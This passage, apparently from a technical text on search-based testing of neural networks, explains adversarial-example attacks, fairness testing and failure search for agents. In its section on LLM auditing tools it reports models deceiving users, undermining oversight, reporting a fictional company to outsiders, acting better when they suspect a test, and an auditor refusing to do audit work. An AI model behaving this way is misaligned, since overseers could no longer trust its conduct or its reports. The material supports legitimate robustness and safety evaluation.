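For a permitted change of ε, lowering x1 reduces the score by 3ε and raising x2 reduces it by another ε. The lowest possible score is 0.15 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.0375, where violations begin. Below that size, the invariant holds at seed c, so no search could find a violation. The formula is exact because s falls whenever x1 falls or x2 rises, anywhere in the input range, so the lowest score is at the corner of the square with the lowest x1 and highest x2. In a real network, the slopes change as the input moves, so the gradient at the seed gives only an estimate.

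### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this step the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇v(x))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Multiplying by ε then gives the largest change the tester allows for each input whose entry isn't 0. In the fast gradient sign method, v is the training loss.

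Gradients also explain why changes too small to notice can flip a label. If the network is roughly linear near the seed, the step raises v by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, and this sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if all the slopes have the same size g, the step raises v by 3,072·ε·g. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out and typically move v by about 55·ε·g (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072), so random noise is a weak test of the small-change rule.

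On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a single step with ε = 0.25 made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the images. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits.

### Projected gradient descent

A single long step relies on slopes measured at the seed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many short steps instead and measured the slopes again before each one. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the rule

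x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇v(x(t))) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A run goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every input by α in the direction that raises v.
3. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside. When the limit applies to each pixel, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its value in the seed, and to the legal range.
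4. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the oracle reports a violation.

Here is a run around seed c with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.03, from a start at (0.68, 0.46).

| Step | Before projection | After projection | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.68, 0.46) | 0.28 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.49) | (0.65, 0.49) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.62, 0.52) | (0.62, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.59, 0.55) | (0.60, 0.55) | −0.05 |

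The third step moves x1 too far from 0.65, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. The final score is the lowest possible, 0.15 − 4ε. Without the projection, the search would keep moving away from the seed and report "violations" outside the allowed set.

The random start added a step here, since a run from the seed would have needed two. Random starts help when v has several peaks, because a search that always starts at the seed always climbs the same one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD.

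### The Carlini-Wagner method

PGD looks for a violation within a given distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change δ that produces one. "The label must change" is a condition that a gradient search can't follow, so they turn it into a penalty and minimise

‖δ‖² + β · f(x + δ)

The function f measures how far the wanted label's score is below the highest other score, and it is zero once the wanted label has the highest score. The first term keeps the search close to the seed, the second moves it towards a violation, and β sets the balance between them.

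In the example network, f is max(0, s). While β is small, the minimum lies at δ = −(β/2)·(3, −1), where s is 0.15 − 5β. With β = 0.01, the search settles at (0.635, 0.505), where s is 0.10 and the class is still A. With β = 0.03, it reaches (0.605, 0.515), where s is exactly 0 and the class is B. This is the nearest violation by straight-line distance, about 0.047 away. The search moves x1 three times as far as x2 because s changes three times as fast with x1, so this split lowers s the most for a given total distance.

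In theory, any larger β would give the same point. In practice, Carlini and Wagner found that with a large β, the early steps reduce f without keeping the distance small, so they used binary search to find the smallest β that works. They ran 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps, which makes the method far slower than PGD.

Carlini and Wagner had to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels to this range after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so they write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel value.

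### Choosing the settings

Attack studies usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which the search finds no violation. A lower figure means a stronger search. Images that the model mislabels before any change also lower the figure, so it mixes ordinary errors with violations.

The loss is the number that the search tries to raise. One option is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. It is the usual training loss, so the code for it already exists. But when a network is so confident that p rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the search stops. The margin, which is the highest other score minus the correct label's score, avoids this if the search computes it from the raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tested the margin formula on digit images, aiming at randomly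 chosen wrong labels. It succeeded in 44% of cases when computed from the probabilities and in all cases when computed from the raw scores.

The choice of loss often matters more than the details of the steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 43 networks that various groups had trained to resist small changes. PGD with momentum and a well-chosen fixed step reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Replacing the fixed step with an adaptive one lowered each figure by less than a percentage point. Cross-entropy still did best on networks with deliberate randomness.

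The step size and the number of steps need to be chosen together. Large steps jump over narrow violations, and small ones may not reach the far side of the allowed set, which can be 2ε away from a random start. On digits with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, so a run could move each pixel by at most 0.4, while the far side could be 0.6 away. On CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, they trained against 7 steps of 2 and tested with 20 steps of the same size.

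Each restart repeats the search from a new random point. The table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network under increasingly thorough searches. They had trained the network on violations found by PGD.

| Search | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
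| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The most thorough search took 50 times as many steps as the 40-step run and lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points. A tester with a fixed budget has to weigh the extra drop against covering more seeds.

An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, while a targeted one pushes towards a chosen label. Untargeted search takes less computation, and any wrong label violates the small-change rule. But running a targeted search for each of several labels often finds more violations, because an untargeted search may commit early to a label it can't reach. On photographs, Croce and Hein found the targeted version stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons, and on one network it cut accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted version had nine runs per image and the untargeted version had five, which accounts for some of the gain. On digits, the untargeted version did slightly better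 on most networks.

The norm and ε define the invariant, so the tester should choose them based on the intended use, not on what the search handles best. Mądry and colleagues point out that ε has a sensible upper limit, because anyone who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. The usual values of ε are 8/255 per pixel or a straight-line distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 per pixel or a straight-line distance of 3 for ImageNet.

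Testing at a single ε also doesn't show how the result changes with ε. In the example network, the smallest change that violates the invariant is 0.0375 for seed c, 0.275 for seed a and just over 0.375 for seed b. The invariant therefore holds at two of the three seeds when ε is 0.1, at one when ε is 0.3, and at none when ε is 0.4. A method that finds the smallest change gives the results for every ε at once, while PGD needs a separate run for each ε.

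### AutoAttack and the current standard

A gradient search has so many settings that a developer can easily run a weak one and wrongly conclude that the model is strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to tune the search. It runs four searches with fixed settings and counts a violation if any of them finds one.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints that get closer together, such as steps 22, 41 and 57 in a run of 100. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it goes back to the best point so far. The search therefore explores the allowed set with long steps early on and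 refines the result with shorter ones later.

One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a margin that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio. For an image that the model still labels correctly, it is

DLR = −(top score − second score) / (top score − third score)

With scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 1.1, the ratio is −0.3/3, or −0.1. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the network look far more confident but leaves the ratio unchanged. The search uses a variant of this formula that targets each of nine wrong labels in turn.

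The third search, FAB, uses gradients to find the smallest input change that violates the invariant. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so it still works where gradients are useless or misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without randomness. It measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a search that required much more computation. Combining different methods helped. The cross-entropy search alone left one network at 89.48% robust accuracy, while two of the other methods reduced it to zero. Mądry and colleagues' networks fell only about three points below their published figure on CIFAR-10 and about one point on digits. On digits, Square Attack found a robust accuracy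 below the published figure but the gradient searches did not, which is compatible with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient methods.

AutoAttack is still the standard for image models in 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist small input changes, relies on it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack RobustBench's standard tool. Researchers sometimes trim it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images, and it reports accuracies about half a point above those on the leaderboard.

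An attack with fixed settings can still perform poorly if the software is faulty. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks, each scored by how close it came to the best result of all of them combined. Auto-PGD was among the four strongest, but it scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

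Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests a single ε, doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and can't be adjusted to a tester's available computation. They instead combine searches for the smallest change and choose how much computation each gets. On 13 networks not used to design the combinations, the largest version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 for straight-line distance and on 10 for per-pixel limits. The per-pixel gains are under one percentage point on every network, and performance was measured against the best result from their own pool of attacks. AutoAttack was not designed for that measure, and they had to run it at ten values of ε to get a curve. It remains a sensible default for a tester who needs one per-pixel figure, but the newer method is more useful to anyone who wants the whole curve.

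### Other invariants

None of this machinery is specific to labels. A tester with a different invariant replaces v and the projection and keeps the rest.

Suppose compression turns the −0.3 in the example network into −0.4, and the search is for an input on which the network and its compressed copy disagree. The copy's score is always s − 0.1, so the two disagree when s is above 0 but no higher than 0.1. A suitable violation score v is the smaller of s and 0.1 − s. At seed c, s is 0.15 and v is −0.05, so the search lowers s. With α = 0.1, it lands at (0.55, 0.60), where s is −0.25 and both versions answer B. The gradient of v now points the other way, so the next step returns to seed c, and the search would alternate between these two points forever. A step of 0.05 still skips the range where the versions disagree, but a step of 0.025 leads to (0.625, 0.525), where s is 0.05 and the copy's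 score is −0.05, so the original answers A and the copy answers B. Auto-PGD's halving rule is designed to break this kind of cycle.

For monotonicity, the search is over pairs of inputs. Suppose s is a credit score and x1 is income, and the rule is that s must not fall when x1 rises by d. Then v = s(x1, x2) − s(x1 + d, x2), and its gradient is the difference between the model's gradients at the two inputs. If d can vary, the search may shrink it towards zero, because v then approaches zero and appears to improve, so the tester should fix d or set a minimum. The two gradients can also cancel. At seed c with d = 0.1, both are (3, −1), which leaves the search without a direction. Random starts get around this. They would show that v is −0.3 in some places and −0.2 in others, but never higher, because s rises by at least 2 for every unit of x1, so the rule holds for x1. The same rule for x2 fails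 on every pair, since s always falls as x2 rises.

Some models output a number, so a search can't aim to change their label. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran PGD on two networks that predict a car's steering angle, using the squared error of the angle as the loss. To test whether the angle stays near its original value, a tester could instead use the squared difference from that value. The gradient of this loss is zero at the seed, where the difference is zero, so PGD needs its random start.

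### What the method requires

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights. Without them, a tester can search on a similar network and try the results on the real one, but this attack is weaker. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% using the network's own weights, but only to 64.2% using those of a separately trained copy. Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, not its weights.

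The violation score has to be differentiable, with a gradient that isn't zero almost everywhere. A label's gradient is zero almost everywhere because the label stays constant and then jumps, so every method here works on scores or probabilities. Rounding causes the same problem inside a model that stores its activations in 8 bits. Random outputs make the gradients noisy, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 of them at each step.

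Gradient search also needs inputs that are continuous, or close to it. Pixels take only whole values from 0 to 255, and Carlini and Wagner's changes were sometimes so small that rounding could undo them. They repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time until the violation returned. Words and categories such as job titles have no values in between, so a gradient step on them generally produces something that isn't a valid input.

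## Searching over text, tables and simulated scenarios

Discrete inputs such as words are an obstacle to a gradient search, and so is limited information about the system being tested. A bank that buys a credit model may only be able to submit applications and read the decisions. A driving simulator may report only whether the car crashed, and only at the end of the drive.

A search can still learn from its own results in such cases. It repeats four steps:

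1. Propose one or more tests from the allowed set.
2. Run the model on them and compute the violation score.
3. Keep the tests that score best.
4. Vary the kept tests to get the next proposals.

This is almost the same as the fuzzing loop in TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, except that the third step keeps tests based on their violation score instead of new coverage. The search also needs less access to the model because it uses only the outputs, while a fuzzer has to read the activations.

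### Ways to choose the next test

One option is to estimate the gradient from queries. At seed c of the example network, (0.65, 0.5), raising x1 by 0.01 gives a score of 0.18 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.12. The score changes by 0.06 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope is 3, which matches the value computed from the weights. The slope for x2 takes two more queries. Doing this for every pixel of a photograph would take too many queries, so in practice a search measures the slope along a few random directions, which gives a rougher estimate.

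Random local search makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves, without estimating slopes. Square Attack, one of the four searches in AutoAttack, works this way on images, again using the margin as the violation score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced it in *Square Attack* (2019). It changes one square patch of the image at a time, at a random position. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early changes are coarse and later ones fine.

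Square Attack also keeps the image at or near the largest permitted change, instead of moving gradually outwards from the seed. The example network shows why this saves queries. Around seed c, with changes of up to 0.1, the lowest score is at a corner of the allowed square. A search that tries only corners might start at (0.75, 0.60), where s is 0.35. If it then flips the change to x1, its second query finds a violation at (0.55, 0.60), where s is −0.25 and the class is B.

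On ImageNet photographs, the search method of Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier query-only method when the change to each pixel was limited. It even succeeded more often than gradient-based searches on some standard benchmarks.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests. In each round it discards the low-scoring tests, then makes new ones by altering the survivors and by combining parts of two of them. For example, the points (0.58, 0.42), with s = 0.02, and (0.70, 0.60), with s = 0.20, are both in the allowed square around seed c and in class A. Combining x1 from the first with x2 from the second gives (0.58, 0.60), where s is −0.16 and the class is B. Combining tests helps when the parts contribute roughly independently, as they do here. When the effect of one part depends on the others, combining two good tests often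 produces a bad one.

All of these methods need fast queries and a score that distinguishes a near miss from a clear pass. If a test takes an hour and returns only "crashed" or "didn't crash", a tester can train a second, much faster model to predict which tests will fail. The search then uses this model to rank thousands of candidate tests and runs only the most promising.

### Loan decisions and protected attributes

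In a table, each input is a row of attributes, many of which are categories or whole numbers. Suppose a loan model uses income, savings and years at the current address, each a whole number from 0 to 10, along with the applicant's sex, coded 0 or 1. It adds income, savings and twice the sex code, and approves the loan if the total is at least 12. Years at the address have no effect. Changing the sex code changes the decision exactly when income and savings add up to 10 or 11, which happens in 21 of their 121 combinations, or 17%.

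Random sampling would find a violation in about one of every six pairs. Themis, the tool presented in *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), takes this approach. It draws random values for all the attributes, then changes only the protected one and compares the two decisions. Comparing approval rates between groups can miss this kind of discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, a bank approves a random 30% of one group and the 30% of the other group with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but the bank is using different rules for the two groups.

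Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 decision systems, 12 of them from earlier work that had tried to avoid discrimination. Some of the techniques for removing discrimination produced decisions that depended on the protected attribute for as much as 98% of one part of the input range. The group also ran fewer tests by skipping any set of attributes that contained a smaller set that had already failed. This works because a test that may change race, age or both will find at least as much discrimination as a test that changes race alone.

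Themis chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones, so it measures how common violations are rather than steering toward them. The share it finds is an estimate for the whole range of possible applications. Galhotra and colleagues note that a bank may care only about applications that resemble its own customers', for which the share could be quite different.

Aequitas, a tool from 2018, adds a second phase. According to *Fairway* (2020), it first samples at random and then makes small changes to each violation it finds. In the loan model, suppose the first phase finds a violation for an applicant with income 5, savings 6 and 5 years at the address. There are six ways to change one of these values by 1. Lowering income or savings keeps the violation, raising either one removes it, and changing the years at the address makes no difference. So four of the six neighbours are violations,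 compared with 17% of random applications. Aequitas also tracks which attributes have led to violations when changed, and picks them more often.

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) uses gradients in both phases, so it needs the network's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. The first phase works as follows:

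1. Start from a real record and try every other value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for both copies.
4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that attribute by one unit in that direction, in both copies. Clip any value that leaves its legal range.
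5. Repeat up to ten times.

If the search starts at income 2 and savings 3 in the loan model, both gradients point upwards, so it moves to (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 6). The last pair adds up to 11, which is a violation. But large steps can miss a narrow fault. If sex added one point instead of two, only a sum of 11 would be a violation, and a search that started at (2, 2) would miss it by jumping from 10 to 12.

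The second phase starts with two copies that already receive different decisions and looks for more pairs like them, so it mostly changes the attributes with the smallest gradients, in a random direction. For the loan model, this means changing years at the address, and nearly every such test produces another violation. But these violations all show the same fault with a different number of years, so a large count doesn't necessarily mean that the tester has learned much.

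This scheme works poorly for categories. In a worked example on US census records, Zhang and colleagues' search moves the native-country attribute down one unit from 100, the code for a missing value. Only 40 country codes exist, so clipping changes the resulting 99 to 39, the highest code. The new record is valid, but country codes have no natural order, so a gradient with respect to them means very little.

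Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on census records, a bank's marketing data and German credit records. The table below shows the number of violations found. In these runs, the first phase began from 1,000 starting points (600 for credit). For the second phase, both tools received the same violations and ran 1,000 tests around each.

| Data and protected attribute | Phase 1, Aequitas | Phase 1, ADF | Phase 2, Aequitas | Phase 2, ADF |
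|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 658 | 216 | 598 |
| Census, race | 95 | 456 | 153 | 526 |
| Census, sex | 37 | 334 | 189 | 321 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 872 | 221 | 708 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 448 | 750 |
| Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 142 | 337 |

When both tools ran from start to finish, ADF found about 25 times as many distinct violations as Aequitas on average. That overstates the benefit of using the gradient, because ADF also ran many more tests. Each violation found in the first phase leads to another 1,000 tests in the second. With age as the protected attribute in the census data, ADF generated 491,650 distinct tests and Aequitas 56,955. On average, 40.9% of ADF's distinct tests were violations, compared with 18.2% of Aequitas's. The first-phase numbers aren't directly comparable either, because one ADF start can involve ten steps. The second phase gives the fairest comparison,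 and there ADF found about 2.5 times as many violations as Aequitas.

Zhang and colleagues left out Themis because an earlier comparison had found it much less effective, so there is no matching count for purely random sampling. They did include Symbolic Generation, which approximates the model with a decision tree and uses a solver to find inputs that follow different branches. In 500 seconds, ADF found about 6.5 times as many violations as Symbolic Generation, but the share of tests that were violations was nearly the same (42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for Symbolic Generation), so the gradient's advantage here was speed. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the Symbolic Generation code themselves because the original wasn't public.

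None of these tools checks whether a generated applicant could exist. *Latent Imitator* (2023) criticizes earlier fairness testing for this. Its method needs only to query the model under test. It searches the compressed representation of a generative model for realistic applicants near the tested model's decision boundary.

### Swapping words

Text is harder still, because changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. To test the rule that a paraphrase keeps its label, the tester defines the allowed paraphrases by listing acceptable substitutes for each word. A 20-word review with ten substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, which is too many to try.

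The usual shortcut is to rank the words by influence and change the most influential first. A search can rank them by gradient if it has access to the model's weights, or otherwise delete each word in turn and measure how much the score changes. It then tries the substitutes for the top word, keeps the best one and goes on to the next word. For the 20-word review, this takes at most 220 queries. The search may miss a violation that requires two changes, neither of which helps on its own.

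Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to text classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. As before, the rule covers pairs of inputs. Two comments that differ only in which country, religion, race or ethnic group they name must get the same label. The search makes the same edits to the rest of both comments, replacing a word with one of the ten words whose vectors are most similar to its own. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears.

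One experiment used a network trained on Wikipedia comments and started from 1,000 comments that mentioned a country. Swapping the country alone changed the label of 31 of them. Among the rest, random substitutions produced 29 violations, ADF produced 131, and a second version of ADF, which estimates the effect of every permitted substitution, produced 401. The corresponding single-comment attacks, which push one copy towards the other label without considering its partner, produced 119 and 308 respectively. So most of the improvement over random substitution came from following the gradient, and a smaller part from using a score designed for pairs.

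Words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the ten nearest words to "Jews" include "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis". This does limited harm when a rule compares paired texts, because both copies receive the same substitution and should still get the same label. The same list would produce many false alarms under a rule that a paraphrase keeps its label.

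Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. People decide what to test, and software generates more examples from theirs. The tester fills in a table that pairs linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, with three types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines the types. A minimum functionality test checks simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, and a directional expectation test makes one that should affect it in a known way.

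An invariance test for a classifier of airline reviews might replace the destination. A template such as "The crew on my flight to [city] was [adjective]", with 50 cities and 20 adjectives, gives 1,000 sentences, and the 50 sentences that share an adjective should all get the same label. A directional test might add "I will never fly with them again" to a review and check that the predicted sentiment doesn't become more positive. This is the text version of the rule that a credit score must not fall as income rises.

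CheckList has something like coverage, but of a list of capabilities that people wrote rather than of the network's neurons. It has no violation score and no search loop. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. In another study, the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier used it to find new bugs, even though they had already tested the classifier extensively. The results show that the structure helps people think of tests, but not that it works better than steering, because neither study compares it with an automated search.

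### Choosing which episodes to run

For a system that acts over time, such as a driving program, one test is a whole episode. The tester sets the starting conditions, the system makes hundreds of decisions, and the result may be only a pass or a fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two such systems in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over.

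The median body-controlling agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so a tester could run as many episodes in testing as in training and see no falls. There is also no obvious way to guide a search, because nearly every episode returns the same result, "did not fall".

Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails much more often early in its training, and the training program has already run those episodes. Their method has two parts:

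1. Train a network on the old episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training that the agent had reached.
2. Draw many new starting conditions, pick the one with the highest predicted probability and run the real agent on it. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

The search uses only the predictor's ranking of situations, so the predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate. For example, if the early agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, but in the same situations, the predictor may badly overestimate how often the finished agent fails and still rank the situations correctly.

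The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents in each setting.

| Setting | Random testing | Failure predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Simulated body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |

The ratios are also medians, so they don't quite match the rounded numbers beside them. The saving in time is smaller because the predictor needs training. For driving, random testing took 2.7 hours on average and the predictor took about six minutes, including five minutes of training. For the simulated body, random testing took 77 hours and the predictor took 76 minutes.

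A simpler alternative was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused falls during training, beginning with the most recent. For the median agent, this found a fall after about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to handle every one of those conditions, so the method fell back on random testing. Unlike this method, a predictor can generalise from old failures to new conditions that resemble them.

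The method's main assumption is that the finished agent fails in situations like those where its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. The assumption held in two simulated worlds, one of which varied only in track shape. The predictor would have no examples of a serious fault that appears late in training, perhaps because the agent has learned a new and riskier way to move.

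Some earlier attacks on trained agents created inputs outside the range the agent was trained on. This search draws every starting condition from the simulator's ordinary distribution, so random testing would eventually find the same failures. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often failures occur, correcting for the deliberately skewed choice of episodes.

### Language models as searchers

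A language model that can use tools must also be tested over whole episodes. The invariant might be that the model never deceives its user, and a test might be a twenty-turn conversation in which the model reads files and sends emails. Random changes to such a conversation mostly produce nonsense, but a second language model can propose sensible changes. This has become a common way to organise the search since 2025.

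Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an openly available tool of this kind. It involves three models: the target, which is the model under test, an auditor that conducts the conversation, and a judge. An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, including what to look for. Petri's term for this description is a "seed instruction".
2. The auditor writes the target's instructions and the first message.
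3. The target replies. If it calls a tool, for example to open a file, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor reads the reply and decides how to continue. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
5. When the conversation ends, the judge scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a scenario in which the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode to test whether the target will encourage the person's destructive plans.

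This is the same loop of proposing, scoring, keeping and varying, run at two levels. Within a conversation, the auditor's reading of the replies takes the place of a violation score, and returning to an earlier turn corresponds to keeping a promising test and varying it. The judge's scores come too late to guide that conversation. They are used in the outer loop, where researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the worst ones and revise the scenarios.

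Anthropic reports that in the inner loop, early auditors gave up after one refusal or kept repeating much the same request, and seldom used the option of going back. Rewriting their instructions helped. The auditors were also poor at inventing scenarios, so people still had to supply them, although a model could turn one good scenario into many variants.

Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models, acting as autonomous agents in a fictional company, also tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. To examine this further, the researchers changed the documents so that the company was doing nothing wrong, for example by describing the water it released as clean. The models reported the company less often, but some still did. The open-ended search found the behaviour, and a controlled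 comparison, similar to metamorphic testing, then showed that it could occur without actual wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the tool to 181 scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them, because a target may behave better than usual when a conversation looks like a test. For the third version, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently, and handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

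*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, starts from a behaviour instead of a scenario. One model works out what the behaviour involves, then writes scenarios that could bring it out. Another model runs the scenarios, playing both the user and the tools, without going back to earlier turns. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of generated conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now combines the two, generating scenarios and passing them to Petri's auditor and judge.

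Elicitation rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a behaviour appears in ordinary conversations, since every scenario was designed to provoke it. To test such comparisons, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show ten different quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell them from the unmodified models. It could for nine. The tenth was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unmodified model promoted itself about as much. This is encouraging, although a quirk that comes from an explicit instruction is probably easier to bring out than one that arose in training.

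The result also depends on which model does the searching. For one quirk, a tendency to become more and more cheerful, most of the searchers that Gupta and colleagues tried produced a gap of about six points between the altered and unmodified models, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A tester using only GPT-5 might have concluded that there was little to find. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a later comparison of auditors that had no extra material with others that had real transcripts or a real codebase, reports that this material can matter as well. Some combinations are missing from its results because the auditor, GPT-5.6, refused to do the job. Such refusals, which never occur in a pixel search, mean that a language model may search least thoroughly for the behaviours that worry testers most.

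Recent work also tries to reduce how much the auditor has to invent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) places the target inside the kind of software that surrounds it in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes transcripts of real programming sessions, cuts each one off at some point, and has the auditor continue from there, steering towards one specified behaviour. A separate judge for each scenario looks only for that behaviour and counts it only if it occurs after the cut. Like the ordinary photograph in a search over images, the real session is a starting point that the tester knows to be realistic, and the search moves only as far from it as necessary.

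## What direct comparisons of the two approaches found

A fair comparison of adversarial search and coverage-driven generation would give both methods the same model, allowed set, oracle and amount of computation, then count the violations each finds. None of the studies below does all of this. The two that came closest were both from 2020. One compared a coverage-guided fuzzer with a gradient attack, and the other added a coverage term to the attack. Researchers have since repeated the first experiment on larger images and tested coverage on language models.

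### A fuzzer against a gradient attack

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter with PGD on eight image classifiers. Three were LeNet networks for handwritten digits, two were larger networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, and three read house numbers in street photographs. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. In the table, the success rate is the share of these images that the network mislabelled, and the change is the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over the images.

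| Network | Success, DeepHunter | Success, PGD | Change, DeepHunter | Change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| House numbers, network 1 | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
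| House numbers, network 2 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| House numbers, network 3 | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD had a higher success rate than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, while making much smaller changes. DeepHunter did better on VGG-16, but that may reflect PGD's settings more than any advantage of coverage, because in a later experiment by the same group, VGG-16 labelled only about 1% of PGD's images correctly.

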